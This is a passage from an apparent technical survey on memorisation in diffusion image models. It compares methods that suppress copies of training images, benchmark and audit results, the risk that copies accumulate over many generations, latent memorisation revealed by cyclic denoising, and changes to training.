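Jaziri and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They ran five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same memorised prompts and 50 DDIM steps at $\eta=0$. They applied every method to every run, so differences between detectors do not affect the comparison. They also combined GeoSteer-DM, one of the five, with each of the other four, using the same starting noise.

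| Method | Copy rate alone | Copy rate with GeoSteer-DM | CLIP score alone | CLIP score with GeoSteer-DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 9.6% | 27.9 | 26.2 |
| Reduced attention to particular words | 13.8% | 3.8% | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 19.1% | 2.5% | 27.1 | 25.7 |
| Random tokens in the prompt | 24.0% | 5.5% | 27.9 | 26.3 |
| Optimised prompt embedding | 26.8% | 6.6% | 27.8 | 26.0 |

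All five methods reduced copying even though the sampler added no noise after the start, so suppression during generation does not always require stochastic sampling. Random tokens are a particularly clear case because the randomness enters through the prompt while the sampler stays deterministic.

The choice of direction again made a difference. Jaziri and colleagues also tried a version of GeoSteer-DM that looked for the direction with the greatest effect on the network's internal features, instead of on the guidance gap. It differed from the standard version only in how it computed the direction, and used the same rule for changing the guidance. Its copy rate was 14.2%, compared with 9.6% for the standard version, but its CLIP score was higher, at 27.0 instead of 26.2.

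Of the methods in the table, SPELL has the closest theoretical link to stochastic sampling, because its early corrections may be less accurate with an ODE solver. But its rule for moving the estimate out of a protected ball uses no random numbers.

There is less evidence about how well methods developed for deterministic samplers work when the sampler adds noise. AMG's test with DDPM shows that computed pushes can work despite the noise, but the CIFAR-10 models in that test rarely copied even without AMG. Its test with DDIM used a different model with much stronger memorisation, so comparing the two tests cannot isolate the effect of the sampler. A direct test would keep the model, prompts and starting noises fixed and raise $\eta$ from 0 to 1, with and without the correction.

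## How much copying remains and what stays in the model

The copy rate means little without a measure of whether the images are usable, because a sampler that returned a blank square for every prompt would have a copy rate of zero. It also describes only the images from one test, so a rare copy can still appear in longer use. The network may still be able to produce the images that the correction suppressed.

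### Scoring similarity and quality together

Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) built *MemBench*, a benchmark that measures both copying and image quality. It has 3,000 prompts that each make Stable Diffusion 1 reproduce one of 151 known images, and 1,500 prompts for version 2. They generate ten images per prompt, then record the highest SSCD score and the share of images scoring above 0.5. They also report the CLIP score and, to measure visual quality, an aesthetic score assigned by another network. Finally, they apply each correction to ordinary photograph captions to see whether it harms the results for prompts that didn't need it.

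The table shows some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 DDIM steps.

| Correction | Highest SSCD of ten | Images above 0.5 | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 45.1% | 27.3 | 5.25 | 32.1 |
| Four random tokens | 0.282 | 9.4% | 26.4 | 5.15 | 30.6 |
| Four random numbers | 0.287 | 8.9% | 26.4 | 5.10 | 30.4 |
| Reduced attention to particular words | 0.283 | 7.1% | 26.0 | 5.17 | 31.3 |
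| Optimised prompt embedding, moderate | 0.312 | 5.9% | 26.9 | 5.14 | 32.1 |
| Optimised prompt embedding, strongest | 0.096 | 0.1% | 24.2 | 4.97 | 32.1 |

The strongest setting almost eliminated detected copies, but it had the lowest CLIP and aesthetic scores in the table. Hong and colleagues warn that a drop this large in CLIP score may mean the images are only loosely related to their prompts. This method preserved the scores for ordinary captions, whereas random tokens and numbers lowered them.

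A good CLIP score does not rule out damage either. Hong and colleagues show distorted images that have low similarity to the training image but still match the prompt well. They added an aesthetic score to catch such cases, but averaging can hide them. If a correction lowered the score of one image in 20 by two points and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.1, the same as if every image had lost 0.1. When Hong and colleagues looked at the lowest-scoring images, they found damage with every method.

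The researchers entered the prompts into an image search engine to find out how much similarity the prompts require. The results had an average SSCD similarity of 0.088 to the memorised images and a CLIP score of 31.0. Pictures can therefore match these prompts without copying, although real photographs are a demanding standard for a model whose uncorrected CLIP score is 27.3.

Asthana and Belagiannis used MemBench to test a version of prompt-embedding optimisation that minimises their own detection signal. They ran it and three older methods at five strengths each. Settings with lower SSCD generally also had lower CLIP and aesthetic scores, so a method can look better at preventing copies because it ran at a stronger setting. At equal CLIP and aesthetic scores, their version had lower SSCD than minimising the plain guidance gap or reducing attention. Compared with the method of Jeon and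 colleagues, it had better aesthetic scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but slightly lower CLIP and aesthetic scores on version 2.0.

Hong and colleagues' method of finding prompts may favour some corrections over others. They searched for wording that produces a large guidance gap at the first step, and prompt-embedding optimisation reduces this same gap. Their set probably lacks prompts that produce copies without a large gap. The 3,000 prompts are also mostly variations on a much smaller number of originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 3,000 unrelated prompts would.

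### The October 2026 audit

SSCD scores partly reflect content, so two different photographs of the same kind of room can score higher than two unrelated pictures. A fixed threshold of 0.5 does not account for how similar an ordinary output would be to the image paired with its caption. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, measured this baseline and used it to audit the four kinds of correction in MemBench.

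Only 61 of the memorised images were still available online. The controls were 300 captions whose training images Stable Diffusion 1.4 had not memorised. The audit works as follows:

1. Generate images from the prompts for a memorised image, and take the median of their SSCD scores against that image.
2. Generate 12 images from each control caption, and take the median of their scores against that caption's own training image.
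3. Count the controls that score at least as high as the memorised image. Add one to this count and divide by 301 to get a p-value.
4. Certify images as memorised with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the cutoff so that on average at most 5% of the certified images are false discoveries.

The second step compares each control with its own source because a caption describes its image. Majhi and Bagchi also tried ranking each source against random images, but this wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls. They regenerated the controls with each correction switched on, since a correction could also change the similarity of ordinary outputs.

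Without a correction, the audit certified 36 of the 61 images. The cutoff was a median similarity of about 0.18, far below the usual threshold of 0.5. The next table compares this result with the corrected runs. The second column gives the median over the 61 memorised images, and the third gives the mean over the controls.

| Correction | Similarity, memorised images | Similarity, controls | Images certified | Images with any output above 0.5 | Outputs above 0.5 |
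|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.329 | 0.064 | 36 | 39 | 24.7% |
| Four random tokens | 0.056 | 0.052 | 11 | 22 | 9.4% |
| Four random numbers | 0.066 | 0.058 | 10 | 22 | 10.0% |
| Reduced attention | 0.068 | 0.057 | 6 | 17 | 6.3% |
| Optimised prompt embedding | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0 | 21 | 4.0% |
| The same, stronger | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0 | 9 | 1.2% |

Every correction lowered the median similarity from 0.329 to between 0.046 and 0.068, close to the control level of 0.048 to 0.061. All 36 certified images became less similar to their outputs under every correction, while similarity for the controls changed by less than 0.01, so the decline is specific to memorised images. Under the two random changes to the prompt, the images that remained certified had not been more strongly memorised beforehand than those that lost certification.

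The last two columns show that copying can continue even when the median similarity is near the control level. If a prompt produces 21 images, and two are near-exact copies scoring 0.9 while the other 19 score 0.05, the median is 0.05, the same as for an ordinary caption. With the milder embedding optimisation, the audit certified nothing, yet 21 of the 61 images still had at least one output above 0.5. For a typical image among these 21, about 8% of the outputs scored above 0.5.

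Majhi and Bagchi recommend applying the same comparison to each image's highest score to find occasional copies. With 12 outputs per image from the uncorrected model, this certified about 46 images, compared with 35 using the median.

The audit measured similarity, so it does not show whether the new images were good or matched their prompts. All four kinds of correction change the prompt, its embedding or the network's attention. The audit did not include methods that alter the sampling step directly, such as sparse repellency and stability constraints.

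In a second audit, of Stable Diffusion 2, the choice of reference image strongly affected how much copying was detected. Majhi and Bagchi matched 197 memorised prompts to 164 training images by caption, and the audit certified none of them. Of the 1,576 outputs, 1,184 had an SSCD score above 0.5 against some image in the set, but only 40 did against the image matched to their own caption. Many of the training images were product photographs that show the same room with different flooring. The model had memorised the shared room, so comparing an output with only one version missed most of the copying.

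### A small remaining rate over many images

If each image independently has a probability $p$ of being a copy, the chance of at least one copy among $n$ images is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With a remaining rate of 1%, this is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, for 100 images.

| Remaining copy rate | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | above 99.9% |
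| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A test that detects no copies can still miss a low rate of copying. Huang and colleagues' result for stability constraints is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, at which 1,000 further images from similar prompts would contain six copies on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 independent images without a copy.

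These rates apply only to memorised prompts, which may be a small part of all requests. With 100 such prompts in a million requests, as in the earlier example, a 1% rate again gives a 63% chance of at least one copy. The risk can also be concentrated in a few prompts. If a prompt returns copies 8% of the time, generating 12 images from it gives the same 63% chance.

With a deterministic sampler, an operator can keep the chance of a copy from growing with repeated generation by fixing the seed along with the model, prompt and settings. Every run then produces the same image, so one check covers them all. The operator could, for example, approve a set of prompts and seeds in advance and offer only those.

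The guarantee covers only the seed, prompt and guidance scale that were checked, and a change of software or hardware can alter the image slightly. If every request gets a new seed, a deterministic sampler accumulates risk in the same way as a stochastic one. A stochastic sampler becomes repeatable if the operator fixes its per-step noise as well as its starting noise. The reliability of a check is also limited by the similarity test and the reference images it uses.

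### The weights after suppression

None of the corrections described so far changes the trained weights, so anyone who has the weights can run them with an ordinary sampler and get the original behaviour. A company that generates images on its own servers can apply a correction to every request, but, as Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Dori*, users can easily switch off such methods in models they run locally.

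Memorised images can also pass to later models built from the same weights. RealisticVision 5.1 is a community model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which continues the training of version 1.4. Majhi and Bagchi certified 30 memorised images for RealisticVision 5.1, and 29 of these were among the 36 for version 1.4. A correction made only in the sampler is not copied with the weights, so each distributor would have to add it again.

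Kowalczuk and colleagues studied pruning, which sets selected weights to zero and is intended as a more permanent fix. With the original captions, one pruning method reduced the share of memorised images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce from 98% to 20%, and another reduced it to zero. With other inputs, the pruned models could still reproduce 99% and 72% of the images. The same test did not recover images that the model had not memorised, so the copies must have come from information that remained in the weights.

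These experiments did not test corrected samplers, but a sampler correction gives even less reason than pruning to think that the images are gone, because it leaves all the weights in place. The results also matter for a service that keeps its weights private, because a correction that works on the known captions may fail on other inputs that produce the same image.

### Latent memorisation

A network can also store training images that it hardly ever produces in ordinary sampling. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, call this latent memorisation. They study it with cyclic denoising, which adds some noise to an image, denoises it and repeats the process on the result. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, introduced the technique and found that memorised images persist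 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 even though ordinary sampling rarely produces them.

Verma and colleagues trained a model on 4,096 small greyscale face photographs from CelebA. At one stage of training, only 0.1% of its ordinary samples were copies by the ratio test. They then ran cycles that went a tenth of the way along the noise schedule, with a stochastic DDPM sampler and new noise each time. After 500 cycles, more than 30% of the runs had reached a copy. At an earlier stage, when ordinary samples contained no copies, cycles with less noise brought the share to 9.8%.

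Part of this increase could reflect the number of attempts. With a copy rate of 0.1%, 500 independent images would have a 39% chance of including at least one copy. But each cycle covers only about 100 of the model's 1,000 timesteps, so 500 cycles need roughly as much computation as 50 full runs, which would have a 5% chance of producing a copy. The 30% counts only runs whose current image is a copy, and leaves out runs that produced a copy only in an earlier cycle.

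Copies accumulate because a run enters the region around some training images more easily than it leaves. The noise changes the image a little in each cycle, until the image happens to come close to one of these. Denoising then pulls it towards that training image, and the next addition of noise is usually too small to carry it away. With much larger additions, which went 40% of the way along the schedule, the share of copies hardly rose.

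Random noise can lead a run towards a copy as well as away from one. An operator who redraws the noise to avoid a copy stops at the first image that isn't one. Cyclic denoising continues past such images, and the run tends to stay at a memorised image once it reaches one.

A theorem by Verma and colleagues explains why runs stay there. It assumes the exact score of the noised training set and an exact stochastic reverse process. Each cycle adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and then returns a training image, chosen with the probability that the noisy state came from it. These probabilities are the weights in the empirical optimal denoiser.

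Let $d_j$ be the distance from one training image to another image $j$, and start a cycle within a distance $r$ of the first image. If $r$ is less than a quarter of the distance to its nearest neighbour, the chance that the cycle ends at a different image is at most

$$A(r)=\frac12\sum_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_j(d_j-4r)}{8\sigma^2}\right).$$

After one return, the next cycle starts at the training image, so $r=0$. The chance of returning in all of the first $M$ cycles is therefore at least $(1-A(r))(1-A(0))^{M-1}$, if $A(r)$ is below 1.

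In the example with training points at −1 and +1, the distance is 2. A cycle that starts at +1 and adds noise of 0.5 has at most a 6.8% chance of ending at −1, so the chance of ten consecutive returns to +1 is at least 50%. With noise of 0.2, the chance of 500 consecutive returns is above 99.9%.

The theorem does not cover how a run first gets close to a training image. With the exact score, every cycle ends at some training image from any starting point, whereas the trained face model often needed hundreds of cycles to reach one. For a trained network, the evidence that runs stay near training images is experimental. Verma and colleagues started runs close to training images in a model that had fully memorised 512 faces. In 87% of runs, every output over 100 cycles stayed within a tenth of the distance to the nearest other training image. When they halved this tolerance, only 3% of runs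 met it.

A cyclic denoising run can settle on an image that is not a copy of any training image. Early in a CIFAR-10 model's training, 51% of runs under one setting settled on pictures such as stripes and nearly uniform colours that matched no single training image. The share fell to 1% later in training. Someone without the training set can therefore use cyclic denoising to find stable images but cannot be sure that they are copies.

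Verma and colleagues applied cyclic denoising to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and some runs that began with an image that was not a copy reached a training image after dozens of cycles. They did not test it together with a suppression method, so it is unclear how well any of these methods would prevent copying over repeated cycles. Even so, a low copy rate in ordinary sampling is weak evidence that the weights contain no memorised images.

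### Changing the training instead

Changes to training alter the weights, so their effect remains when someone downloads the model and uses an ordinary sampler. When Dodson and colleagues omitted medium noise levels when training on pictures of cars, FID improved from 3.72 to 2.35 as copying fell. The network still predicts at those noise levels during sampling, but it can no longer fit individual training images there.

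They repeated the experiment with 1,024 greyscale faces and a model that used 1,000 timesteps. Leaving out different ranges of timesteps had very different effects:

| Timesteps left out of training | Copy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 100 to 200 | 43% |
| 100 to 275 | 13% |
| 100 to 350 | 9% |

The widest of these gaps prevented the most copying, but mid-range gaps, such as 150 to 250, gave the best balance with image quality. A developer would have to find the right range for each dataset. Both experiments used small images and models without prompts, and their copy rates come from ordinary samples. A test with cyclic denoising would show whether the networks had stored fewer training images or had only become less likely to produce them.

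The same caution applies to stopping training before copies appear. In a model that Verma and colleagues trained on 1,024 faces, the network began to respond differently around training images than around other faces after 65,000 steps. The first copies appeared in ordinary samples at 90,000 steps. A developer who stopped training between these points would see no copies despite this difference.

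Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of an already trained model so that inputs that had produced memorised images instead gave different pictures with similar content. After five passes through the fine-tuning data, their test could recover only 2% of the memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% from version 2.0. On version 1.4, FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Training only a small set of added weights did not work, and an older method for removing individual images left 39% of the memorised images recoverable.

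This kind of fine-tuning requires a list of memorised images, so it cannot target undiscovered ones. Preventing memorisation during the original training would not need a list, but Hong and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had tested such a method by training a large diffusion model from scratch. Corrections during sampling are much easier to try on an existing model, and an operator can adjust or remove them without retraining it.
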